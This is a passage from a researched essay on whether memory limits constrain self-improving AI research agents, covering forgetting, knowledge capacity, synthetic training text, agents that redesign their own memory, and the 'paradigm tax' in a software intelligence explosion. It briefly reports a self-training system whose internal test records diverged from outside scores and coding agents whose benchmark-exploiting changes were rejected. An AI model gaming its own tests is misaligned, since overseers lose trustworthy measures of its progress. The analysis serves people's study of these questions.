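Weak feedback could have the same effect, because a system that cannot tell good changes from bad ones will soon keep both. Chen and colleagues rank types of feedback by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom, and find that systems have improved most where feedback is most reliable. In the disease task, the studies contain misleading correlations, and no system found the real pattern. But reliable feedback is not enough by itself. The games in *SelfImprove-Bench* return an exact score,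 and HyperAgents still made no progress on new levels of Hero.

Bad feedback can also hide a plateau. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, an automated system that ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks. Partway through, new versions were setting records on the system's internal test without improving on an outside one. The system detected the mismatch and began to treat new internal records as suspect. Without the outside score, the system would have seemed to be improving the whole time.

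The fixed model probably also limits how much stored experience can help. In *ContinualSkillBench*, learning from a hundred tasks in each of the five fields raised GPT-4o's average score from 0.21 to 0.28. Using a better model made a much larger difference, as GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 0.56 with no experience.

Better models do not necessarily learn more from experience. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Sonnet 4.6 gained more from raw history than the larger Opus 4.7, and Gemini 3 Flash gained more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *SkillLearnBench* that using a stronger model did not reliably produce better skills. A stronger model seems to raise a system's performance without necessarily increasing how much the system improves with experience.

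Of these explanations, the fixed model has the best support as a limit on how good a system can get, but the one clear plateau is best explained by the system having nothing more to learn. Neither explanation involves a memory limit. A direct test would start with a system that has stopped improving. If it improved again after its memory was cleaned up, with the model unchanged, then noise in the memory had been the cause. Giving it a new model with the same memory would test whether the old model was the limit.

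### What can theory rule out?

Some researchers have tried to prove limits on self-improvement that would hold for any system of a given kind. Chen and colleagues collect several of these results, and none is mainly about memory.

One argument concerns computability, or which problems a program can solve given unlimited time. If a system revises itself a finite number of times without outside help, it stays in the same computational class, because a program that rewrites itself is still a program and cannot become able to solve problems that no program can solve. This leaves plenty of room for improvement, since every advance in AI so far has stayed within that class.

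Jafari and colleagues study runaway growth, in which capability would increase without bound in finite time. They link capability to the resources behind it and derive conditions under which physical and informational limits rule out such growth. A system could fall well short of runaway growth and still improve very quickly.

Whitfill and Wu use an economic model and data on four laboratories from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether more thinking can replace more computing power in AI research. In one version of the model, it can. In another, which accounts for how large frontier experiments have become, limited computing power holds research back. The result depends on which version is right.

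Schaul's argument comes closest to including memory. He argues that a closed system, one that learns only from what happens inside it, could master any ability if its feedback is informative and matches the real goal, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity. Capacity presumably includes room to store what the system learns, but he assumes that there is enough of it.

The best-known argument for a limit comes from Hector Zenil and concerns models that train on their own output. A new model that learns to reproduce the old model's output exactly is the same as the old model, and if sampling errors make it different, nothing ensures that the difference is an improvement. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) conclude in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that a model does not improve merely by matching its own output.

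How much outside information would be enough? In a simple version of their model, each generation learns from a mixture. A share αₜ comes from outside data with distribution P, and the rest comes from the previous model, Qₜ:

Qₜ₊₁ = (1 − αₜ)Qₜ + αₜP.

Subtracting P from both sides shows that each round multiplies the model's remaining error by 1 − αₜ. After t rounds, the share of the original error that remains is

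βₜ = (1 − α₀)(1 − α₁) … (1 − αₜ₋₁).

With no outside data, βₜ stays at 1 and nothing improves. With 10% outside data in every round, 12% of the error remains after 20 rounds. The error can still disappear in the long run if the share of outside data shrinks towards zero, provided it shrinks slowly enough. If the share is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., the remaining error after t rounds is 1/(t + 1), which tends to zero. If the share falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ..., the error never drops below half its initial value.

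According to Chen and colleagues, Zenil's argument requires an outside signal that never vanishes. Zenil and colleagues now think that requiring a minimum share of outside data in every round is too strong, for the reason this calculation shows. The calculation assumes that each model learns its mixture perfectly. It also defines success as matching P, so it describes a model catching up with the outside data rather than surpassing it.

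Zenil and colleagues say that to surpass it, a system needs to propose explicit programs, equations or theories and test them against something other than its own output. They call this symbolic model synthesis, but accept that a neural network could do it. The test can be an experiment, a proof checker or a measurement, and doesn't have to involve a person. The agent in the running example trains a real model in every experiment and measures the loss, so it already receives an outside signal. The argument therefore applies to models that learn only from their own output, and much less to automated AI research.

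It does help to explain why raw history is so hard to beat. A theorem called the data-processing inequality states that processing data cannot add information about its source. If X is what happened in the world, Y is the log and Z is a summary of the log, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The best summary of experiment 12 can reveal no more about the damaged text than the log does, although a model may still find the important line more easily in the summary. Zenil and colleagues make a similar point about finite systems, for which the way information is arranged affects how much of it they can use.

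Memory also affects whether training on a model's own output does harm. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* describes model collapse, in which successive models lose variety as they train on earlier models' output. It says that even a very small proportion of such output can cause collapse. Zenil and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on whether the original data is kept, as well as on the proportion of generated text. Replacing the original data with generated text can erase rare events, whereas adding generated text to the original data can have a very different result.

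An agent that has lost the log of experiment 12 can run the experiment again. In research of this kind, forgetting usually wastes time and computing power but does not end progress. Much more of both is wasted when the forgotten result came from a training run that took months.

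## Can new knowledge be trained into the weights?

The systems in the last two sections kept everything they learned in files, and their fixed models probably limited how good they could get. Training changes the model itself. If the agent in the running example could train each month's findings into its weights, it would no longer have to search for them or fit them into its context window, but it would risk catastrophic forgetting.

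### Why new training disturbs old abilities

A training step lowers the loss on the current batch of text and takes no account of anything outside it. If L_new is the loss on new material and L_old is the loss on what the model learned earlier, one small step on the new material has roughly this effect:

change in L_old ≈ −η ∇L_old · ∇L_new.

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the step lowers both losses, but when they point in opposing directions, the step raises the old loss.

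Training a network to give a new answer can make it lose an old one, even when some setting of its weights would give both. One simple network has two weights, w₁ and w₂. It multiplies its two inputs by them and adds the results. With both weights at 1, it correctly outputs 2 for the input (1, 1). Suppose it is then trained to output 3 for (1, 0). Because the second input is 0, training changes only w₁, which rises from 1 to 3. The network now outputs 4 for (1, 1). Weights of 3 and −1 would give both correct answers, but training on the new example alone leaves w₂ at 1.

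Replay fixes this by mixing old examples with the new ones, which would lead the two-weight network to 3 and −1. Another remedy is to restrict what training can change. The most common method of this kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a table of weights W and trains a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA.

If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the correction has rank 16, B and A together contain about 131,000 numbers, while W contains 16.8 million. Transformer compares LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but would not turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

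Neither remedy helps when the model has too few weights to fit everything it must learn. If the small network must also output 2 for the input (0, 1), no pair of weights produces all three outputs, so the network needs more weights.

### How much do models forget?

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, taught a model with 2 million weights four tasks in turn, including addition and sorting digits. With ordinary training, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed each time it learned a new one. They eliminated this forgetting by using replay without storing any old examples. Before each new task, a frozen copy of the model generated examples of the earlier tasks.

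The method adds a second term to the loss,

L_total = L_new + λ L_replay,

where λ sets how strongly training protects old behaviour. The replay term worked best when it penalised any change in the model's probabilities for the next token, rather than simply training on the old text again.

In a more realistic task, Marek and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion weights, to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Replay also worked here, almost entirely preventing a loss of accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. In another experiment, a model with 205 million weights learned less from new training on mathematics, and forgot more, with LoRA than with ordinary training. This is only one setting, but it is a reason not to assume that a smaller update causes less forgetting.

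Replay worked much less well when the model was nearly full. A model with 6 million weights, trained on about 17,000 tokens per weight, could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, while a model trained on 20 tokens per weight could improve without that loss. Large models are usually closer to the second case. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion main weights and 45 trillion training tokens, was trained on about 80 tokens per weight. Tokens per weight is a crude measure of fullness, since some text contains much more new information than other text, but 80 is far below 17,000.

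Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, measured forgetting in models of up to 12 billion weights. They traced much of it to the output embeddings of tokens that rarely appear in the new text. Output embeddings are the numbers a model uses to score each possible next token. Each training step raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the others, so the score of a token that never appears only falls, which is a likely reason for the forgetting. A one-line change to the optimiser removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in each of the seven configurations that trained stably. In the one that taught Korean to a Qwen model, combining the change with replay removed 79.8%.

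Korean text leaves most English tokens unused, but an agent's research logs would use much the same vocabulary as its earlier training. This kind of forgetting might therefore matter less for the agent, and the fix would then help less.

These results show that forgetting is often preventable, but the models are far smaller than the ones laboratories would use for research, and the tests are narrow. *CapTrack* (2026) points out that most studies of forgetting cover only a small part of what a language model can do. A model could keep its score on general-knowledge questions and still get worse at checking its own work.

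### Is there enough room in the weights?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a model can store by training it on invented biographies. Each person's birth date, university, employer and other details are chosen at random, so the model cannot infer one from another. Excluding the name, each biography contains 47.6 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

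"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" measured how much knowledge models with 1 million to 500 million weights stored when trained on up to 10 million biographies. It calculated this from each model's loss on the words that carried the facts. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored at least 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) instead trained models of 100,000 to 20 million weights on random strings, in *How much do language models memorize?* Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that has memorised a string assigns high probability to its tokens, so a compression program using the model needs fewer bits to store it. The bits saved across all the strings give the amount memorised. This amount grew with the number of strings,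 then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on random facts, showing them each fact up to 40,000 times, and got a result close to the lower figure.

| What the models memorised | Number of weights | Exposures per fact | Bits per weight |
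|---|---|---|---|
| Invented biographies | 1 million to 500 million | 1,000 | 2 to 2.3 |
| Invented biographies | 1 million to 500 million | 100 | About 1 |
| Random strings | 100,000 to 20 million | Varies with the number of strings | About 3.6 |
| Random facts (1,560 or more) | Up to about 320,000 | Up to 40,000 | 2.04 to 2.19 |

Basareh and colleagues also claim that the width a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts, and they suggest that language models may therefore have much greater capacity than earlier estimates implied. Their claim leaves out the embedding table, which has a row of weights for every person or thing in the data. In the largest experiment, the table had about 316,000 weights and the rest of the network had 4,617. With the table included, capacity was still about 2 bits per weight, even with 40 times as many exposures as Allen-Zhu and Li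 used.

A model with 10¹² weights can hold 2 × 10¹² bits, or about 250 GB, at 2 bits per weight, and 450 GB at 3.6 bits. The agent's 200 experiments produce about 4 million tokens a month, which take up 16 MB as plain text. So 250 GB is enough for more than 15,000 months of complete, uncompressed logs. A real model has already used some of this space for other knowledge, but 1% of the 250 GB would still hold 13 years of one agent's logs.

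A laboratory with thousands of agents could fill the space much sooner if it tried to keep everything. Storing the weights less precisely could also reduce capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li found that reducing the weights to 4 bits after training cut capacity to 0.7 bits per weight, which would leave 88 GB in the example. A model trained at 4 bits from the start might do better.

Nobody has directly measured capacity in a model with a trillion weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It tested 93 open-weight models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, on obscure facts that they could not work out by reasoning. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Li concludes that better training methods can compress reasoning skills but not facts.

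Larger models know more obscure facts, probably in part because they can store more. But they may also learn more from each appearance of a fact, so Li's results do not show that smaller models are full. A laboratory can also choose the facts it needs and repeat them during training, which Li's test does not cover.

### How often must a model see a fact?

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a model needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach full capacity, and with 100 it stored half as much. These figures are averages over whole datasets, so a particular fact may not need 1,000 exposures. But they suggest that a model is unlikely to learn about a jump in the loss by training on a single log line that records it.

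These exposures take a lot of computing for the amount of information stored. Training one model on 10 million biographies took 64 GPUs 8.5 days. Excluding names, those biographies contain about 60 MB of information, which an ordinary drive can write in about a second.

Real training shows a similar pattern. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the frequency of a fact in the training text strongly predicted whether an OLMo model, whose training data is public, could recall it. However, *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models forgot 5.2% of very frequent facts and learned 8% of facts that appeared ten times or fewer, so timing and wording probably matter too.

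Timing matters because models forget facts between exposures. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) found that this forgetting follows a power law in OLMo-7B, so the model loses a fact quickly at first and then more slowly. When trained with smaller batches, the model forgot faster and needed to see facts more often. This is a particular problem for an agent that trains on each experience as it happens, because its batches would be tiny.

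Irrelevant text further reduces how much useful knowledge a model stores. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures as they did without the junk. When the useful text was preceded by a special marker, they stored half as much. A laboratory could mark its important findings in the same way, but it probably would not have marked the line about step 3,000.

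The laboratory could avoid this choice by repeating everything. Training on the agent's 4 million tokens a thousand times would mean processing 4 billion tokens. At about six operations per weight per token, that takes 1.7 × 10²¹ operations for a model with 70 billion weights. With 64 chips each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the training would take about 18 hours, or a day and a half with an equal amount of replay. This would be affordable for one agent each month but expensive for thousands of agents. Repeating the logs also would not ensure that the model could use what it had memorised.

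### Making more training text from a few documents

Allen-Zhu and Li note that a model trained on only one wording of a biography can memorise it word for word and still be almost unable to answer questions about it. Varying the wording makes the knowledge usable, and it did not reduce the models' capacity. So a laboratory with only one account of a finding can have a model write many more accounts in different words.

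Yang tested this approach, which he calls synthetic continued pretraining, on the 265 specialised books and articles mentioned earlier, which total only about 1.8 million tokens. He first tried rephrasing each document, but this produced too little variety. His next method, EntiGraph, has a language model list the people, things and ideas in a document, then write about how they relate to one another there. A document with 50 such items has 1,225 possible pairs, so a short source can produce a lot of varied text. Ordinary next-token training on this text then updates the model's weights.

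| Llama-3-8B | Without the texts | With access to the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| After training on EntiGraph's text | 56.2% | 62.6% |

Training produced about 80% of the gain the original model got from having the texts. When both models had the texts, the trained one did slightly better, so the knowledge in its weights helped beyond retrieval alone. But the questions were multiple-choice, and the model could rely on all of them being about the same small collection.

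In the running example, EntiGraph might connect gradient clipping with the jump at step 3,000 if it listed the jump as an item to write about. But it looks for relations within one document at a time, so it would not connect experiment 12 with experiment 180 unless someone put both logs in the same document.

Yang also used relations between documents in a method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. It finds pairs of related documents in the training data, such as a research paper and code that implements it, and trains a model to write one from the other. That model, rather than a stronger one, then writes new documents for training a fresh model. For the same amount of computation, this achieved about 40% of the improvement that unlimited real data would have given over repeating a fixed dataset. The new documents make relations already in the data easier to use in training but add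 no information about the world, so the result is consistent with the data-processing inequality in the previous section.

### Learning to write better training text

In Yang's method, people decide how the model should write its training text. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a system that learns to write better training text. The model writes a "self-edit", which is material for training itself, and SEAL trains a copy of the model on it. If the copy then solves the test problem, SEAL reinforces that self-edit, making the model more likely to write similar ones.

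The main demonstration used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. SEAL learned from 11 puzzles, with 15 self-edits for each. On eight new puzzles, with five self-edits each, 72.5% of the self-edits led to a correct answer. Self-edits from a model that had not learned to write them succeeded 20% of the time, and the model without adaptation solved none of the puzzles.

This is one of the clearer examples of a system improving its own method of improvement, because the model learned to teach itself better. The example is very small, though, since the 72.5% is 29 successes in 40 attempts. The puzzles were also chosen because the model could solve them under the best training settings.

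SEAL also teaches models facts from short passages. The model uses a template written by people to generate text from a passage, such as a list of its implications, and is then trained on that text, which updates its weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that this training stores the contents of one passage but does not make the system better at storing the next. The study therefore let the model write its own templates, giving the system more control over how it learns.

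Forgetting remains a weakness. *STABLE* (2025) notes that SEAL doesn't check whether a new edit damages earlier knowledge, so successive edits can overwrite one another. The paper proposes a gate that rejects or scales down harmful edits. An agent making 200 updates a month would need something similar, because if each update destroyed 1% of what remained of an old skill, only 13% of the skill would be left by the end of the month.

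### Weights that change at different speeds

Another approach is to redesign the network so that it can keep learning while it runs. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary transformer as having memory at two extreme speeds. Attention takes in each new token immediately, while the layers that store most long-term knowledge stop changing when training ends. The paper proposes memory that updates at a range of speeds between these two.

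Their continuum memory system replaces one block of stored knowledge with a chain of blocks. Each block has its own interval C and accumulates corrections over C steps before changing its weights:

θ ← θ − Σ ηₜ f(θₜ; xₜ), once every C steps,

where xₜ is the input at step t and f is the correction that the learning rule calculates from it. One block might change every thousand tokens, another every million, and a third hardly ever. If new material overwrites something in a fast block, a slower one may still have it, and the design includes a way for slower blocks to pass knowledge back to faster ones. Only a few blocks change at any moment, which keeps the cost down.

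Google built a model called Hope that combines this memory with a component that learns how to change its own weights. In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) report that Hope predicted text and answered common-sense questions better than standard transformers. It also found information in long texts better than several other recent designs. But the versions tested had only 760 million to 1.3 billion weights, and the publication Transformer notes that Google did not test whether Hope could acquire new skills in real-world settings.

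The continual-learning researcher Bing Liu told Transformer that the idea was not new and that Hope was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Behrouz himself doubted that the method was enough for continual learning.

A follow-up, *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), gives one reason for that doubt. Hope strengthens memories as it uses them, so it favours whatever comes up repeatedly. It also learns only from the current context and can miss how new knowledge fits with old. The follow-up adds an offline stage to consolidate memories, which it compares to sleep. The agent could need such a stage because it would not recall the jump in experiment 12 until experiment 180, and by then Hope might have lost the memory.

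### Retraining as slow consolidation

In ordinary products, new knowledge mostly enters the weights when the developer trains the next model on new text and results mixed with older data.

Over two years, Li asked successive models about Hackergame, a Chinese computer-security contest. In May 2024, GPT-4o correctly reported that the contest existed but gave made-up names for its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly listed 19 challenges from the 2023 contest. By April 2026, several models could name challenges from more than one year. These dates show how slowly a minor fact can enter the weights, though they do not measure any one company's training cycle because the models came from different companies.

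Research agents produce findings much faster than this. Yang's automated researcher tests 128 ideas in each round of its pretraining task. The original training run takes 36.9 minutes on a machine with eight chips. If every run took that long, one machine would finish a round in about 3.3 days and could test about 7,000 ideas in six months, over some 55 rounds. More machines would shorten each round.

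Suppose a laboratory releases a new model every six months and needs three months to train and test it. A finding made just before the data cutoff reaches a released model in three months, while one made just after the cutoff takes nine. In nine months, the agent in the running example completes 1,800 experiments and writes 36 million tokens of logs, so it needs good external memory even if the next model eventually learns everything important.

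The laboratory could update its model more often, since a month's training for one agent would take a day or two by the calculation above. Testing may then take longer than training. After each update, the laboratory has to check that the model learned the right lessons and kept its old abilities, including those that standard tests of forgetting miss. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, warned at Davos that safety tests done before a model learns something new may no longer be valid afterwards. A laboratory that updated its research model every night would have to repeat those tests every day or rely on results from an earlier version.

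## Could self-improvement remove its own memory limits?

Human AI researchers invented the compressed cache, the skill store, replay and the other remedies for poor memory. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and a system that automated all of it could also work on its own memory. The slowdown factor k would then not be constant. Poor memory might make each round take five times as long today but only twice as long a few rounds later, because the system had improved its memory by then.

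This is a good reason not to treat present memory limits as permanent. But the system would have to do the research to remove them while its memory was still poor.

### Agents that redesign memory

Agents can already do a small part of this work. *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (Xiong, Hu and Clune, 2026) describes ALMA, in which GPT-5 writes memory software that GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, uses while playing four text-based games. Each design is a Python program that stores information after a game and retrieves information before the next one. Within that structure, GPT-5 can write any code, including new kinds of database and new rules for searching them.

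ALMA keeps every design in an archive with its score and logs. At each step it picks up to five designs, favouring those that scored well and that it has rarely picked. GPT-5 reads their logs, writes new designs and fixes any errors. GPT-5-nano then plays some games to fill each new memory and others to test it. After 11 steps ALMA had produced 43 designs, and Xiong and colleagues tested the best one for each game on new tasks.

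| Memory | Success with GPT-5-nano | Success with GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 41.1% |
| Best design by people | 8.6% | 48.6% |
| ALMA's designs | 12.3% | 53.9% |

The designs differed from game to game. For household chores, GPT-5 wrote a memory that recorded where objects were and how rooms were laid out. For a puzzle game with changing rules, it wrote a library of strategies. The gains were uneven. GPT-5-nano's success rate in a text adventure rose only from 5.4% to 6.2%, which could be chance, and one human design beat ALMA's when GPT-5-mini played the puzzle game.

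The results with GPT-5-mini matter most for self-improvement. ALMA had tested its designs only with GPT-5-nano, yet they also helped the stronger model. A laboratory might therefore be able to keep its improved memory software when it replaces the model.

*MemPro* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to long conversations. GPT-5.4 repeatedly rewrote the software that GPT-4o-mini used to store and search them. Over 15 rounds, the score rose by 7.6 points on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. Five changes each set a new best score.

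| Change to the software | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (starting version) | 77.33 |
| Answer questions about time with a specific date or period | 79.10 |
| Combine memories differently for different types of question | 80.88 |
| Count events and work out durations explicitly | 82.12 |
| Search more when a question needs more evidence | 83.46 |
| Pick out the key passages before combining the evidence | 84.93 |

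All five changes affect how the system finds and uses memories, not what it stores. Some other versions lowered the score, so MemPro keeps the old versions and can return to any of them. The score rose by about 4.6 points in the first five rounds, 1.4 in the next five and 1.6 in the last five. So MemPro was still improving after 15 rounds, but the improvement was not speeding up.

The rewritten software also had a serious weakness in recalling what the assistant itself had said earlier. On another benchmark, MemPro answered only 60.7% of these questions correctly, while a plain search of the conversation got 98.2%. Liu and colleagues point out that the answers often depend on the assistant's exact words. They attribute part of the gap to GPT-4o-mini, since the same software scored 98.2% with a different model. An agent that redesigned its own memory could lose details in the same way, even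 if its average score rose.

A redesign can also overfit, fixing the failures the agent studied without helping other users. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Reglos*, using their company's product, an assistant that remembers users' preferences. A coding agent wrote changes to the recall software, and a model from another company rejected any that exploited quirks of the benchmark. Four accepted changes raised accuracy on the development questions from 54.2% to 60.7%. Later, adding a specially trained search model raised accuracy from 63.4% to 67.7% for users the agent had never seen.

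That last gain came from learning what to leave out, such as facts the user had asked the assistant to forget. Accuracy on questions about the user's preferences hardly changed. The company also traced 159 wrong answers to their causes. The assistant had failed to store or retrieve the necessary fact in only 20% of them. In 31%, the fact was in the context and the model still chose the wrong answer. Better software might present such facts more clearly, but fixing some of these errors probably requires a better model.

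In all three systems, as in Recuris, the agent that designs the memory does not use it. In ALMA, GPT-5's own memory is the archive, which people designed. An experimenter could give the designer the best memory it has produced and check whether its later designs improve faster. The models' weights also stay fixed, except those of the small search model in Reglos. Xiong and colleagues accept that this may limit what any design can achieve. To go further, an AI system would have to invent new kinds of model and new ways to train them.

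### The paradigm tax

Inventing new methods could make an AI system worse at research for a while, according to *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Models know today's methods from an enormous amount of human writing. When an AI system invents a replacement for the transformer, there will be no textbooks, blog posts or code about it, so the system may understand its own discovery less well than the method it replaced. Forethought calls the effort needed to make up for this the "paradigm tax".

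The essay starts from the point at which a company's AI systems alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers alone. Forethought expects the AI systems to reach that point through their numbers, speed and knowledge, while still needing far more examples than a person to learn something new. According to Forethought, today's models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. This weakness matters little while research relies on methods that people have described at length, but the AI systems could fall back below the human level once they have moved the field to methods of their own.

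The agent in the running example suspects damaged text when the loss jumps at step 3,000, because people have often described that fault in transformers. With a new kind of network, the agent would not know whether damaged text causes the loss to jump, drift slowly or show no visible change. It would have to find out by experiment and remember the result.

Human researchers also lack experience with newly invented methods. Forethought expects AI systems to eventually become much better than people at learning such methods, because thousands of copies can practise in parallel and read everything the others write. Inexperience should therefore slow AI systems most early on, before they learn efficiently.

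### Why one write-up is not enough

Forethought argues that if an AI system wrote a paper about its discovery, adding that paper to the next model's training data would probably not be enough to teach the model the discovery. It says models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and codebases that used it in different settings, rather than from the original paper. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies support this, since their models needed many exposures to store a fact and varied wording to use it.

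A model could reword the paper announcing a new method a thousand times, which would supply both repetition and varied wording. But the writing about transformers also records what happened when thousands of people used them, including which settings failed and which bugs kept coming back. The first paper on a new method contains almost none of this. By the data-processing inequality, rewording the paper cannot add it, so somebody has to use the method and record the results.

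The AI system can do that itself. Suppose it writes a million worked examples of 10,000 tokens each, or 10 billion tokens. Writing takes about a third as much computation per token as training. With the 70-billion-weight model and the 64 chips assumed in the previous section, writing the examples and training on them would take about two and a half days. Writing uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the work would actually take longer, but a laboratory could easily afford it.

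The experiments could take much longer. If every example needed a real training run of three and a half hours, a thousand machines would take 146 days to complete them. If only one example in a hundred needed a real run and the model could safely work out the rest, the experiments would take 35 hours. The time needed therefore depends heavily on how far a model can generalise from a few real results. Forethought adds that models often learn less from generated text than from human text, and that models trained only on generated text often do worse than models trained on a mixture of the two.

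A more sample-efficient model would need fewer examples. If training were as sample-efficient as human learning, a handful of papers would be enough, but Forethought expects training to reach that level only late in a software intelligence explosion. It also says nobody knows how much the sample efficiency of training has improved so far.

With longer in-context learning, the model would skip the training and read the new method's code, manual and experiment logs each time it needed them. Models already learn much more efficiently this way than through training, but they have trouble combining information across a very long context. Forethought thinks that learning a whole job in context would probably require "neuralese", in which a model builds up internal representations as it works, without having to put every thought into words.

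A company could also avoid the tax by using only methods its models already understand. Forethought counts this as a slowdown too, because the company would pass over promising ideas.

### Does the tax stop acceleration?

Forethought concludes that the bottleneck will slow a software intelligence explosion but will not stop it from accelerating. Humans will not have written about any of the new methods, so the bottleneck should slow each round by about the same proportion. In the essay's example, AI would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. Forethought suggests that the bottleneck might lengthen those periods to 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second would still be a quarter as long as the first.

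Suppose three rounds of improvement would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months without the tax. If the tax makes each round 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and each is still a third shorter than the one before. This holds for any percentage, as long as it is the same in every round.

It may not stay the same. Let Tₙ be the length of round n without the tax and cₙ the factor by which the tax lengthens it. The next round is shorter only if

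cₙ₊₁ / cₙ < Tₙ / Tₙ₊₁.

In this example the right-hand side is 1.5, so progress keeps accelerating only while the factor grows by less than 50% each round. In Forethought's example the right-hand side is 4, so the factor would have to quadruple each round to stop the acceleration. The more sharply the rounds would shorten without the tax, the more the tax can grow without stopping the acceleration.

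| How the tax behaves | First three rounds, in months | First six rounds together, in months |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 12, 8, 5.3 | 33 |
| Every round takes 50% longer | 18, 12, 8 | 49 |
| The factor starts at 1.5 and grows by 20% a round | 18, 14.4, 11.5 | 66 |
| The factor starts at 1.5 and grows by 50% a round | 18, 18, 18 | 108 |
| The factor starts at 1.5 and doubles each round | 18, 24, 32 | 249 |
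| Every round takes six months longer | 18, 14, 11.3 | 69 |

Forethought would be surprised if data bottlenecks made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. If the delay factor grows by 20% each round, progress still accelerates, but six rounds take slightly more than twice as long as without it. So Forethought could be right that progress would accelerate but still underestimate the delay.

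The last row matters because Forethought says the tax makes each new method harder to master "by roughly the same amount". The conclusion follows if that means the same percentage. If it means the same number of months, rounds keep getting shorter but never fall below six months, and progress approaches a steady pace.

A fixed delay is quite plausible because hardware hardly grows during a software intelligence explosion. If each new method takes 100,000 real training runs to understand, and the runs take as long as before, the delay is the same in every round. It shrinks only if the AI system learns to use fewer runs or less compute per run. Better software might well do both, but that is a further assumption.

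New methods could become harder to learn if they build on one another. The first method that an AI system invents will probably have a lot in common with the transformer, and much of what people have written about the transformer will still apply. The fifth may depend on four others that no person has written about. If the system mastered those four, the fifth should be no harder to learn than the first. But if it understood the first method only 90% as well as the transformer, and each later method only 90% as well as the one before, it would understand the fifth only 59% as well as the transformer.

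Forethought expects the opposite, because a better way of learning one new method should help with the next. If the factor falls from 1.5 to 1.25 and then to 1, the rounds take 18, 10 and 5.3 months. Progress is slower at first than it would be without the tax, but then accelerates more sharply.

### What evidence would decide it?

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. But the paradigm tax would be fairly easy to study with existing models. Researchers could test how well a model applies and debugs methods published after its training ended, compared with equally difficult older methods. They could then give the model the original paper, followed by a large set of generated examples and finally records of real use, and measure the resources needed to close the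 gap.

One such test would measure the tax today but would not show whether it grows. To find out, researchers could devise a chain of methods in which each depends on the last, and have a model learn each one only from material that AI systems had written. If learning each method kept taking the same fraction of the time spent inventing it, Forethought's conclusion would hold. If that fraction kept rising, it would be evidence against the conclusion, and the rate of increase would show whether progress could still accelerate. The researchers would also need to have people learn the same methods, since later ones might be harder for everyone.

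Companies improve their training data partly by paying experts to demonstrate difficult tasks, which becomes less useful as models overtake the experts. There is already some indirect evidence on the size of this second, related bottleneck. Forethought notes that the data in many areas is already close to the experts' level, so if progress in those areas has not slowed, the bottleneck is probably small. That would be weak evidence about the paradigm tax, because people have written plenty about the methods in use today.

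### Finding better memory with poor memory

The essay assumes that AI systems can match human researchers before they can learn as efficiently as people. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter doubted this, arguing that judging which ideas deserve an experiment takes experience, which soon goes out of date in a fast-moving field. A system that needs huge numbers of examples might never keep its judgement current, so it might need human-level sample efficiency before progress could accelerate.

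Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes a similar objection in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. He thinks inventing new paradigms is "probably precisely the kind of thing" at which even a very good automated researcher will be weaker. If so, the system would be weakest at the research it most needs. Tom Davidson of Forethought replies that human-level sample efficiency must be possible, because people have it. Even so, a system without that efficiency might not be able to work out how to achieve it.

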